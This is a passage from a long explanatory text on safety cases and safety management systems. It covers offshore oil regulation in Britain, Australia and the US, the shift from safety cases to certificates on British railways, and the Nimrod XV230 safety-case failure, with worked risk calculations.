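A risk calculation can affect a technician's work only if somebody translates it into a requirement for a particular piece of equipment. The offshore regimes do this through safety-critical elements, which are equipment whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. NOPSEMA's assessors always examine in detail whether the operator has identified its safety-critical controls, according to the regulator's *Safety Case Assessment* (2025).

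The shutoff valve on a gas riser is a good example. It sits near the top of the riser and closes in an emergency so that gas from the pipeline cannot reach a fire on the platform. The figures below are invented.

The analyst estimates that the platform's pipework will have a large gas leak once in 500 years and that one leak in ten will ignite. If the valve closes, the fire burns out in a few minutes. If it stays open, the fire may last for many hours, while the temporary refuge can protect people for only one. The analyst assumes that the valve fails on 1 per cent of demands, so the frequency of a fire that lasts too long for the refuge is

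$$0.002 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 2 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per year.}$$

An engineer then writes a performance standard setting out what the valve must do for this calculation to hold. The valve must close within 30 seconds of the signal, because the analyst assumed that little gas would pass in that time. Once closed, it must leak no more than a stated amount. It must fail on no more than 1 per cent of demands and still work after several minutes in a fire. The standard should also list what the valve depends on, such as its hydraulic supply and the detectors that send the signal. In the Norwegian accident described in the previous section, air in a shared hydraulic unit slowed several shutdown valves. A standard that treated each valve separately would have left out the cause.

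An independent verifier then checks whether 30 seconds is the right figure for the riser valve in this fire, whether the company installed the valve it specified, and whether the valve passes a test in the verifier's presence. British installations used to need a certificate of fitness, which an approved body issued after surveying the structure and equipment. In its 1995 evaluation, HSE questioned how far these certificates justified the integrity of the hardware and announced that independent verification would replace them. The operator chooses and pays the verifier, so "independent" means only that verifiers do not check their own work. They may still have a commercial interest in keeping the client.

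The maintenance planner schedules a test every year. Suppose the valve takes 50 seconds to close in the fourth year. Under the standard this is a failure, although a technician without the standard would probably record a pass because the valve closed. The operator must then repair the valve and ask whether 1 per cent is still a fair estimate. If several years of tests point to 5 per cent instead, the estimated frequency of the dangerous fire rises fivefold to $1 \times 10^{-5}$ per year, and the operator must review the safety case.

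The valve does not help if the riser breaks on the seabed side of it, so some platforms have a second valve on the seabed. The whole chain also depends on useful standards and on maintenance being done. In 1995 HSE found a lack of meaningful performance standards across the industry, especially for fire and gas detection and for fireproofing. Thirty years later, at a meeting whose minutes HSE (2025) published, the RMT trade union said that backlogged maintenance was not being done. The claim came without figures, but an overdue test would affect the calculation above in the same way as the longer test interval did for the pressure vessel.

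### The first official review

HSE evaluated the regime in 1995, before the transitional period had ended. It studied its own assessment records and hired researchers from Aberdeen University to survey managers and workers and to estimate costs.

The most direct evidence of reduced risk came from 13 safety cases with enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. HSE added up the operators' estimates and found that expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a cut of about 70 per cent. However, three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction. At the other ten installations combined, expected deaths fell by only about 0.5 a year.

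Operators and their contractors had calculated both figures, and nobody had observed the reduction. Some of the improvements were still plans. HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. That is reasonable for an error that affects both figures, such as an overestimated leak frequency, but not for an optimistic guess about how well a new fire wall will work. Operators also had a reason to report large improvements, because they were asking for permission to operate. HSE thought several influences had probably produced the reduction, including other regulations and changes companies had made for business reasons.

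By March 1995 HSE had sent operators 13 issue notes at level 1 and 575 at level 2. In the sample that HSE analysed, about 45 per cent concerned engineering, 40 per cent hazard analysis and risk assessment, and only 15 per cent management systems, which is odd for a regime that grew out of a failure of management. Only about 10 per cent of the operators' responses led to tangible safety improvements. The rest clarified the safety case or supplied more information.

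Some of the improvements were substantial, though. Six mooring lines were replaced on one floating platform. After HSE objected that the safety case for a drilling rig had not shown the risks to be tolerable, the owner withdrew the case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. HSE also argued that companies did better work because they knew an assessor would read it, so the changes HSE could count might account for less than half of the effect. This is plausible, but HSE had not measured it.

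Managers at nine of the 21 companies surveyed said that the regulations had directly influenced their SMS. Managers at ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. That report had recommended the safety case, so some companies may have acted because they expected the regulations. The sample probably over-represented companies that were coping well, because three smaller companies dropped out when their managers could not spare the time.

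Nineteen companies estimated that they spent £971 million on complying with the regulations from 1992 to 1995. About 80 per cent went on physical changes, including £202 million on temporary refuges. Writing and revising the safety cases took 14 per cent, and the SMS took less than 3 per cent, though most companies had not counted their senior managers' time. Yet managers generally thought that the cheaper changes, to management and organisation, had done more for safety than the engineering work. They may have been wrong, since they saw the new procedures every week, while a stronger refuge makes no visible difference until there is a fire.

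The researchers estimated that the regulations had cost the whole industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, about half of all the extra safety spending since Piper Alpha. Much of the other half went on emergency shutdown valves, which separate regulations had required from 1989. Companies could identify less than £20 million in financial benefits. HSE had predicted benefits of between £2.6 billion and £4.6 billion over 15 years but had expected them to start small.

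### Three decades of leaks

Leaks of oil or gas are a useful warning sign, because a fire like the one on Piper Alpha cannot start without a leak. According to HSE's *Offshore statistics*, HSE's published records of these hydrocarbon releases begin in 1992, the year of the regulations, so they provide no long run of figures from before the regime to compare with later figures.

The number of major releases fell after 2012 and had levelled off at about two a year by 2017, Offshore Engineer reported. In 2018 HSE warned that some releases had come "perilously close to disaster". Major releases fell from six that year to three in 2019, but total releases rose by almost a quarter, according to BBC News' *Offshore oil and gas leaks up by almost a quarter*. Original FM's *Rise in hydrocarbon leaks into North Sea in 2019* gives the totals as 101 and 125, though releases reportable under RIDDOR, the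 British rules on reporting injuries and dangerous occurrences, fell from 85 to 67.

The more recent counts come from two of HSE's quarterly reports, *Quarterly HCR Stats Q4 2023* (2024) and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026), which the trade body Offshore Energies UK hosts on its website. The last column excludes releases that companies reported only under European rules.

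| Year | Minor | Significant | Major | All releases | Reportable under RIDDOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 53 | 20 | 2 | 75 | 51 |
| 2023 | 63 | 20 | 0 | 85 (two unclassified) | 62 |
| 2024 | 65 | 27 | 0 | 92 | 62 |
| 2025 | 48 | 19 | 0 | 67 | 56 |

Most of the fall from 92 to 67 in the last year was in the European category of releases. The RIDDOR count fell only from 62 to 56, which could easily be chance, though it is about a third lower than in 2018 if the counting rules stayed the same. The figures are unvalidated and are not adjusted for the number of platforms in use or how much they produced. An ageing oil province with fewer working platforms should have fewer leaks even if safety management does not improve.

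The absence of major releases from 2023 to 2025 is stronger evidence. If they still happened at random twice a year on average, the chance of three years without one would be $e^{-6}$, or about 1 in 400. Either the rate fell or the classification changed. HSE's 2025 minutes mention large gas releases that received a lower rating because of where they happened or because they were unlikely to escalate. Size does not determine the category. In 2025, a 6,890-kilogram gas release from the Golden Eagle platform counted as minor, while a 0.05-kilogram release on another platform counted as significant. The next major release came in February 2026, when 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, according to HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026).

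Britain has not had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, which is encouraging but statistically weak evidence. One such disaster in roughly the first twenty years of production suggests a rate of about one in twenty years, and at that rate there would still be a 15 per cent chance of going 38 years without another. Low injury rates, such as those NOPSEMA (2026) reported for Australia in 2025, also provide little evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

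### Montara: a well outside the argument

Australia had a serious failure under its own regime. On 21 August 2009 oil and gas began to escape from a well in the Montara field, in the Timor Sea. The operator was PTTEP Australasia, a subsidiary of Thailand's national oil company. A mobile drilling rig, the West Atlas, was working over the well under an accepted safety case. All 69 people got away safely. The well leaked for more than ten weeks, and the rig caught fire before engineers stopped the flow.

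In 2010, an official commission of inquiry traced the blowout to the cement at the bottom of the well, which should have kept the oil and gas in. The cementing had gone visibly wrong months earlier, and the operator had not tested the result properly. Two metal caps should have provided further protection, but the crew never installed one and removed the other, which nobody had tested as a barrier.

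By law, NOPSEMA's predecessor accepted safety cases for facilities, while a department of the Northern Territory government approved well plans. The commission found that the department's scrutiny was poor. The rig's safety case could list a blowout as a hazard and plan an evacuation that worked, but the likelihood of a blowout depended on barriers in a well that another company had designed and another regulator had approved. The well that failed was outside the boundary of the safety case's analysis, like the telephone wires in the *Fault Tree Handbook*.

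A safety case that relies on a barrier needs evidence that the barrier exists, whoever owns it. That applies here too, although one could reasonably say that the safety case did its job because nobody died. Australia later closed the gap between the two regulators by making the national regulator responsible for well integrity and environmental management as well, and that regulator became NOPSEMA in 2012. A rig's owner still had to check what the well's operator had installed.

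### Too long, too technical and too rarely used

Managers told the Aberdeen researchers that they supported the idea of a safety case, but many complained about the paperwork. Supervisors offshore had more procedures to document, and small companies found the process especially burdensome. Drilling companies objected that the regulations responded to a fire on a production platform and did not suit their rigs. One of them had to write a separate case for each of several identical installations.

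HSE took the complaints seriously but kept the requirement. Its assessors had already begun to raise concerns informally before sending an issue note, and it asked industry bodies to write guidance on how much quantitative assessment a drilling rig needed. HSE also complained that some companies submitted the safety case for a new design too late for it to influence the design. Detailed information becomes available only as a project advances, so asking for more of it early is likely to delay submissions further.

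Reliance on outside consultants was a more serious problem. Most companies contracted out their quantitative risk assessment because they lacked the expertise, and some managers then struggled to accept results that conflicted with their experience. A consultant who leaves after the safety case is submitted also can't advise a planner who later wants to change a test interval. Many companies had begun to bring the work in-house by 1995, partly for this reason.

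For the workforce survey, researchers gave questionnaires to outbound passengers at heliports and airports and received 1,102 replies. More than 90 per cent recognised a correct definition of a safety case, and 72 per cent said that having an accepted one made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. However, almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE, and over a fifth thought HSE wrote it. Few had helped prepare one. Workers can become more confident without becoming safer, and those who believe the regulator wrote the case may be less likely to report errors in it.

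About a third of the workers' safety representatives felt poorly informed about the safety case, and 19 per cent did not know that managers had a legal duty to consult them. Some critics thought fear was as much of an obstacle as technical language. In the Commons debate on the Cullen report, the opposition spokesman Frank Dobson called for an end to sackings and blacklisting in the industry. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued more broadly that people who write a document to prove a system safe will look mainly for evidence that it is.

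Regulators have responded to unread documents by judging the SMS on whether people can use it. NOPSEMA's *Safety Management Systems* warns operators that an SMS "divorced from reality" does not meet the law, and that its users must be able to find and understand its documents. NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) calls for continuous updating of the safety case and says that the regulator may withdraw acceptance if an operator fails to revise it when the rules require. To enforce these requirements, an inspector has to go offshore, pick a control from the safety case and ask the person who operates it what it is for.

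## British railways and American offshore drilling: safety management without an operator's safety case

From 1994 to 2006 British law required railway companies to have safety cases. Ministers then replaced the safety cases with a certificate for each company's safety management system (SMS). American offshore operators have never needed a safety case, and after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010 their regulator made an SMS compulsory instead. Companies under either regime must assess their risks, but they don't have to submit a safety case for the whole operation.

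### Why British railways gave up the safety case

Britain introduced railway safety cases at privatisation, when the government split the national railway into a track company, Railtrack, and dozens of train operators. At first Railtrack decided whether to accept the operators' safety cases. In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in London, killing 31 people. The following year the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, recommended that HSE take over this role from Railtrack, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2002). *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* (2000) came into force that December.

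Another answer in Hansard (2002) lists what a railway safety case had to cover, including risk assessments, the SMS, staff competence, train maintenance, contractors, incident investigation and emergency plans. Most of these subjects concern how a company works, so the safety case was already close to a description of an SMS with risk assessments attached. Abolishing it therefore probably removed less argument than the name "safety case" suggests.

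The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) gives the official reasons for the change. A European directive of 2004 required mainline railways to have an SMS and a safety certificate, partly so that train companies could work across borders. The department also wanted to merge three sets of regulations into one. European law explains only part of the reform, because the directive let governments exclude metros. The department considered several options that would have kept safety cases for London Underground, but abolished them there too.

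Another reason for the change was that the railway reformers worried inspectors spent too long assessing safety cases at their desks and too little time checking on site whether companies controlled their risks. Cullen had made nearly the opposite complaint about offshore inspectors, who he said checked hardware and learned little about management. The department expected the change to prevent accidents but could not estimate how many.

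Cost was a fairly weak reason for replacing safety cases with certificates. A new safety case cost a train operator between £70,000 and £120,000, and the department assumed that a certificate would cost 70 per cent as much because it needed less detail. But existing operators had to pay to convert their documents and then renew the certificate every five years. For a typical operator, the estimates ranged from a saving of £81,000 to an extra cost of £50,000 over ten years.

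For the whole mainline railway, the department estimated a net saving of between £470,000 and £6.8 million over the same period. That included £3.6 million from ending exemptions for charter trains, which the department miscalculated. Seventy exemptions a year at £3,500 each come to £245,000, but the department entered £420,000. Correcting this turns the bottom of the range into a net cost of about £1 million. The full reform also added duties on staff fitness and fatigue. RPC's *Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (as amended)* (2016), an opinion from the committee that scrutinises such estimates, gives the original forecast for the full package as a cost to business of £5 million to £9.4 million a year.

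### What the certificate requires

A mainline train operator needs a certificate in two parts. Part A confirms that the regulator has accepted the company's SMS. Part B confirms that the company has made suitable arrangements for the network it will run on. Network Rail, which replaced Railtrack in 2002, needs a similar document called a safety authorisation. The regulator is now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which was called the Office of Rail Regulation when it took over rail safety from HSE in 2006.

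| | Safety case under the 2000 regulations | Certificate under the 2006 regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Once, with a review after three years | For up to five years, then renewal |
| Withdrawal | No provision | The regulator can revoke it |
| Changes to arrangements | HSE had to agree to material changes in advance | The company notifies the regulator |
| Regular check | Annual external audit | Annual safety report to the regulator |

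The certificate is stricter in some respects, because it expires and the regulator can revoke it. But it gives the regulator less control over changes, although a company that changes the type or extent of its operation may need an amended certificate.

Under *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, the safety management system must describe who is responsible for what, how managers at each level keep control, and how workers and their representatives take part. It must also cover risks from contractors, suppliers and other companies on the railway. Companies have separate duties to assess their risks and to cooperate with each other.

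Network Rail, which ran the tracks, objected to the reform during the consultation. The old rules gave it some authority over train operators by requiring them to comply with its safety case. The directive instead treated track and train companies as equals in a shared system. This is fairer to the train operators but relies more on cooperation, and two companies can easily both miss a hazard that arises where their operations meet.

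### What the reviews found

The regulator hired consultants to follow the change for three years, and GL Noble Denton's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2010) reports the results. In the last of four surveys, 16 of 23 respondents agreed safety standards were the same as before. Nine of 15 thought the SMS requirement had not affected safety. Six of 11 said a certificate cost less than a safety case, while eight of 15 said maintaining an SMS cost about the same as maintaining a safety case.

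"No change" was a good result for the reformers, who had promised to maintain safety during the transition. But the surveys were small, and respondents were mostly giving opinions about their own organisations. The label "duty holder" was also unreliable, because a trade union and an equipment supplier had applied it to themselves.

The evidence on inspectors was particularly weak because GL Noble Denton could not obtain records of how much time inspectors had moved from desk work to site visits. It concluded from the surveys that this objective "may be starting to be met", although 11 of 18 respondents said that visits lasted as long as they had under safety cases. It also abandoned its planned cost–benefit analysis because companies had supplied too few figures.

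Later reviews did not fill these gaps. For the Department for Transport and ORR's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems*, published in 2021, officials notified about 400 people and received 32 responses. The duty holders among them represented about 9 per cent of the total. No metro, heritage railway, passenger group or trade union replied. The review recommended keeping the regulations, though 13 per cent of respondents did not think they provided an effective framework.

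A third review, in 2025, found that the 2006 regulations (ROGS) were still working well, according to ORR's *Impact of ROGS*. It recommended merging Parts A and B of the certificate and ending mainline operators' annual safety reports. So the certificate had added some paperwork, although it was partly meant to reduce it. The review also recommended consulting on whether an SMS should have to cover human and organisational factors. ORR enforces the regulations and carried out all three statutory reviews, so none of them was fully independent.

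### Engineering changes still need an argument

A railway company that changes its equipment must still show that the change is safe. On trams, metros and heritage railways, an independent competent person verifies new or altered vehicles and infrastructure that could add significant risk. On the main line, the European common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment replaced this check in 2013, as the Department for Transport and ORR explain. Britain kept the method after leaving the European Union.

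Suppose Network Rail wants to replace lineside signals with instructions on a screen in the driver's cab. It must first decide whether the change is significant. It considers how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the technology is, how easily staff could monitor or reverse the change, and whether several recent changes add up to a large one. If Network Rail decides that the change is not significant, it records its reasons and does not need an independent assessor. This is a weak point, because the company that wants the change also decides whether it needs independent assessment.

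For a significant change, engineers define the system, list its hazards and show that each risk is acceptable. To show this, they can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe, or estimate the risk directly, perhaps with a fault tree. They turn the results into safety requirements and keep a hazard record until they have shown that the finished system meets the requirements. An independent assessment body checks the method and the results and writes a report, but it does not approve the change. The company signs a declaration that it has controlled the hazards, so it remains responsible.

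A direct estimate has to be compared with a target. If the failure of a technical function could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, the usual design target is no more than one such failure in a billion operating hours, or about 114,000 years. The target applies to each function separately, so a network with 10,000 copies of a device in constant use could average one dangerous failure about every eleven years even if every copy met the target.

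Signalling engineers also write what they call safety cases. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, requires each one to contain a definition of the system, reports on quality management and safety management, a technical safety report, references to related safety cases, and a conclusion. The technical safety report must explain why the equipment works correctly and how it stays safe when parts of it fail. A supplier can write one safety case for a product, such as a device that detects trains by counting axles, and reuse it in the safety case for each installation.

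The product's safety case lists the conditions every user must meet, such as a maximum interval between tests. The installation's safety case shows how the railway will meet them, and the railway must then use its SMS to keep meeting them for decades. Someone who lengthens the test interval can invalidate the safety argument without touching the equipment, as the planner did with the pressure vessel. This is easier to do by accident on a railway, because the calculation and the test schedule belong to different companies.

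A detailed approval process can still miss a hazard. In October 2017 a driver on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales reported a fault on his in-cab display. A signalling computer had restarted the previous evening and stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to trains, although the signallers' screen showed them as loaded. One train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. Investigators found that the software could not detect the loss of its data, and that nobody had noticed this weakness during design, approval or testing.

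### Deepwater Horizon and the SEMS rule

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The gas exploded and killed 11 workers. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked for 87 days. As at Montara eight months earlier, the cement at the bottom of the well had failed. A pressure test indicated a problem, but the people on the rig accepted it as a success. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that should have sealed the well, failed to do so.

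The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, enforced detailed technical rules and also collected the government's income from oil. In 2009 it had proposed making four parts of an SMS compulsory. After the accident, its successor issued a much broader rule on Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS), based on a voluntary standard from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade body. The October 2010 rule has thirteen elements:

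- general provisions, including management's responsibilities
- safety and environmental information
- hazards analysis, for the facility and for individual jobs
- management of change
- operating procedures
- safe work practices, including the selection of contractors
- training
- mechanical integrity of critical equipment
- a review before start-up
- emergency response
- investigation of incidents
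- audits
- records

A 2013 revision gave every worker the authority to stop dangerous work and required operators to specify who has the final say on a rig. It also required a plan for employee participation and a way to report unsafe conditions.

An auditor must examine the system within two years of its introduction and at least every three years after that. Operators could originally use their own qualified staff, but since the revision an accredited outside firm has had to lead the audit. The operator sends the regulator the findings and a plan for correcting any deficiencies. It also chooses and pays the auditor, as British operators choose and pay their verifiers.

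*The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) describes SEMS as meant to mimic many principles of the North Sea safety case. Both make individual companies responsible for identifying and minimising major hazards. But an American operator does not need the regulator to accept its SEMS before starting work, and it has no general duty to show that its risks are ALARP.

SEMS also places its duties on the operator, and the rule did not require a drilling contractor to have a SEMS of its own. In Britain the owner of a drilling rig needs a safety case. Nine of the 11 men who died at Macondo worked for Transocean, the drilling contractor that owned the rig. SEMS does address one of the failures there. BP's engineers changed their plan for closing up the well several times in the final days without formally assessing the risks, which SEMS's management of change element should prevent. A safety case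 would not necessarily have done better, as Montara had shown.

### Why the United States did not adopt safety cases

In January 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended rules specific to each facility, "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea" (quoted in Hopkins, *Explaining "Safety Case"*). OE Digital's *Safety case may be in store for US* reports that William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said it had found 79 losses of well control in the Gulf over ten years and that the fatality rate there was five times that of the North Sea.

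Supporters thought writing a safety case would make companies examine their own worst cases. Crum, a North Sea veteran, told reporters that it was harder on the well operator because "it makes you plan very well" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. looks to British model to improve offshore drilling safety* (2010)). The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot make rules, reached a similar view in its 2016 final report on the blowout. It wanted companies to reduce major accident risks to ALARP and document how they had done so, with a regulator able to challenge them.

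The oil industry was divided, and some of its advocates promoted the British model. The American Petroleum Institute's own standard was already central to SEMS, and in 2011 the institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety to help companies apply it. The commission had also wanted an industry safety body but had warned against giving that job to the institute, which lobbies for oil companies.

Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, opposed safety cases altogether. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), she objected that the documents run to several hundred pages and that almost nobody outside the company and the regulator may read them. She considered this self-regulation. An environmental group or a fisherman can read an American technical rule and complain when a company breaks it, but can't do much with a confidential safety case. The Center for Progressive Reform,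 a research group Steinzor then led, called instead for better funding and for an enforcement agency whose mission was to crack down on bad actors, in *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*.

Other critics objected that safety cases let companies decide how much risk their workers should bear. That concern is fair when ALARP rests on a company's own cost–benefit calculation. But the British regulator has come to rely more on established good practice, which gives a company less freedom to choose figures that suit it.

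Staffing was a practical obstacle. The Los Angeles Times reported that Britain had about one inspector for every three offshore installations, while the United States had one for every 56. Matching the British ratio would have taken nearly 19 times as many inspectors. This overstates the shortage, because many Gulf installations are small and unmanned, but a regulator without enough experts to challenge a safety case of several hundred pages would have to accept arguments it could not properly check.

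No single decision ended the idea of a safety case regime for American offshore drilling. The SEMS rule was already in place when the commission reported, and Congress never passed a general offshore safety law in response to the accident. British inspectors can act against a company that has failed to do what was reasonably practicable, even if no rule names the missing measure, whereas American offshore inspectors depend much more on specific requirements. Such a regime would therefore have needed a new legal duty as well as a new document.

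### Comparing the records

The figures behind Reilly's five-to-one ratio predate SEMS. They compare the North Sea with American operators who had to follow technical rules but did not yet need an SMS. The ratio appears to support safety cases strongly, but it cannot be used to separate their effect from that of an SMS. Norway complicates the comparison further because it also sets goals for offshore operators but does not require a British-style safety case.

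The railway comparison has the advantage of covering a single country. The safety case regime was in force for almost all of the ten years from 1997 to 2006. By a rough count, six mainline collisions or derailments killed passengers in those years, and three did in the eighteen years from 2007 to 2024. ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025) describes Britain's rail safety record as one of the best in the world.

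The improvement in safety should not be credited to the certificate. By the end of 2003 the railway had installed equipment that automatically stops many trains that pass a red signal, and over the next two years operators withdrew nearly all of the old carriages that crumpled badly in a crash. Both changes came from specific legal requirements, the kind of rule that safety cases and SMSs were supposed to make less necessary. The accident record still suggests that a railway can drop the company-wide safety case without an obvious loss of safety, at least if it has a capable regulator and keeps detailed checks on engineering changes.

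Those checks can still fail. In August 2020 a train derailed at Carmont in Scotland after heavy rain washed stones onto the track, and three people died. A contractor had not built the drain beside the line as designed, and Network Rail had not entered part of it in its maintenance records, so nobody was inspecting that part. A company-wide safety case would probably not have mentioned the drain. A safety argument for the drainage project might have helped, but only if someone had compared the finished drain with the drawings and made sure it was on the inspection schedule.

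Many offshore companies work in both British and American waters. Researchers could take similar rigs with the same owner in each country and compare their gas leaks, failed tests and overdue repairs, which happen often enough to compare. That would remove some of the differences between companies, but the rigs would still have different regulators and reporting rules.

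## The Nimrod aircraft: every tool present on paper, and a preventable loss

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, serial number XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. The programme had a hazard log, probability ratings, a safety management plan and an independent adviser. The hot pipe that started the fire was in the hazard log, with its fire risk rated tolerable.

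The Ministry of Defence (MOD) asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave concluded that preparing it with proper care would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

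### Fuel and a hot pipe

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. One Nimrod, XV230, entered service in October 1969. Its cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down in flight and restart them. According to SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, the duct ran through the bottom of a compartment beside a fuel tank, close to fuel pipes. The compartment was called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, "dry" because it was supposed to contain no fuel.

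Haddon-Cave blamed design flaws from three periods. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning pack to it in about 1979, so the duct was hot for much of a flight. In 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment.

Investigators had to leave the crash site early because enemy forces were nearby, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. They had photographs and the aircraft's recorders. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct started the fire, but the source of the fuel was less certain. The RAF's board of inquiry thought an overflow during refuelling and a leak from a pipe coupling were equally likely. Haddon-Cave later received new evidence that favoured the overflow. Fuel probably escaped through a relief valve on another tank, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the bay.

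If so, probably nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the regulator Britain set up after the accident, says that the valve and the duct were both working as designed. A fault tree that contains only component failures would leave this accident out. To find it, an engineer needs zonal hazard analysis, which means looking at parts that sit near each other and asking what happens when each does its normal job. AAPWG, a working group on ageing aircraft, explains that many military aircraft entered service before this technique was established, and that later modifications can invalidate an earlier analysis. The Nimrod was old and heavily modified, so it needed this analysis more than most.

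### Who wrote the safety case, and who was supposed to check it

New regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, after work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun. BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two phases, including the hazard analysis. The MOD's Nimrod project team, which supported the aircraft in service, carried out the third phase and decided what to do about the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

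When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", with no settled way to control them, and 30 per cent ("over 30%", according to the Military Aviation Authority) "Unclassified", with no risk rating. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was in both groups. Many of the open entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

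The customer could have found out by reading the reports, but the project team did not read them carefully or follow its own safety management plan. It had put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, then signed off the work although its staff had not read any of the BAE Systems reports. The sign-off made it appear that three organisations had examined the hazards.

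The project team then classified the outstanding risks and rated H73 "Tolerable". Its leader, George Baber, told the inquest that an explosion in the dry bay had been graded "improbable". He said a higher grade would have led to further action, Army Technology reported. A fire there would clearly have been serious, so the rating depended on the estimated probability.

### Errors that all pointed the same way

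The Military Aviation Authority lists the errors in the safety case's account of the bay, all of which made the aircraft look safer.

| Claim in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The bay had fire detection and suppression | It had neither | Anyone who inspected the bay |
| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Aircrew |
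| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others | Maintenance crews |
| A fuel coupling leaked once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Anyone who read the maintenance records |

If the leak rate was meant for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours. Even 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop all year would not reach that total. The rate would be less implausible for a single coupling, but then the analyst should have multiplied it by the number of couplings near the duct.

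In a fault tree, this fire would be above an AND gate, because it requires fuel to reach the bay, the duct to be hot, and nothing to put the fire out. Errors under an AND gate multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst assumes the duct is hot for three minutes of a six-hour flight and that an extinguisher would put out nine fires in ten. If the duct is actually hot throughout and there is no extinguisher, the estimate is too low by a factor of $120 \times 10 = 1{,}200$, not counting any error in the leak rate.

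The mistake about the duct mattered even more for the overflow. Crews refuel in the air long after engine start, so if the duct had been used only during engine start, it would have been cold when the fuel overflowed. An analyst who believed this had little reason to investigate where the fuel might go. The false claim that there was a fire suppression system had a similar effect, because a reader who thinks a fire would be put out is less likely to ask how it could start.

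Earlier incidents could have exposed the errors. RAF experience had already shown that fuel could escape from the relief valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further back. In November 2004 the duct to the air-conditioning pack ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". Yet managers were not tracking the trend in fuel leaks and had not analysed the history of duct failures. The Nimrod programme had no effective rule like the one in the fictional pressure-vessel plant, where a third overpressure reopened the assurance case.

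The "Tolerable" rating also took H73 off the list of unsolved problems. Current guidance in the MOD's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires staff to mark a hazard as closed rather than delete it, and treats the log as the primary source for the safety case. Keeping closed hazards preserves the history, but relying on the log carries any mistake in it into the safety argument. In an article that Haddon-Cave recommended, Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, had warned that an author can claim every identified hazard is under control and simply cite the hazard log as evidence. A reviewer then has to open the log and question the ratings, which nobody did properly for the Nimrod.

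### Thirty years without this accident

Haddon-Cave traced much of the carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew, and the safety case became a "documentary rather than analytical exercise" (Human Factors 101, *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

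A long record is evidence, but it was weaker here than it looked. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from 1989, so by 2005 the relevant record was about 16 years long. If fires of this kind happen at random at a constant rate, 16 years without one show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that they happen less than about once every five years:

$$e^{-16\lambda} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 0.19 \text{ per year}$$

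The rate may not have been constant either. The aircraft was getting older, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were increasing the demands on it.

### An organisation occupied with savings

In 1998, early enough for the RAF to act, a review team from its Inspectorate of Flight Safety reported that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. The team asked for management "closely attuned to the incipient threat to safe standards". In the notes of a meeting that September, its concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

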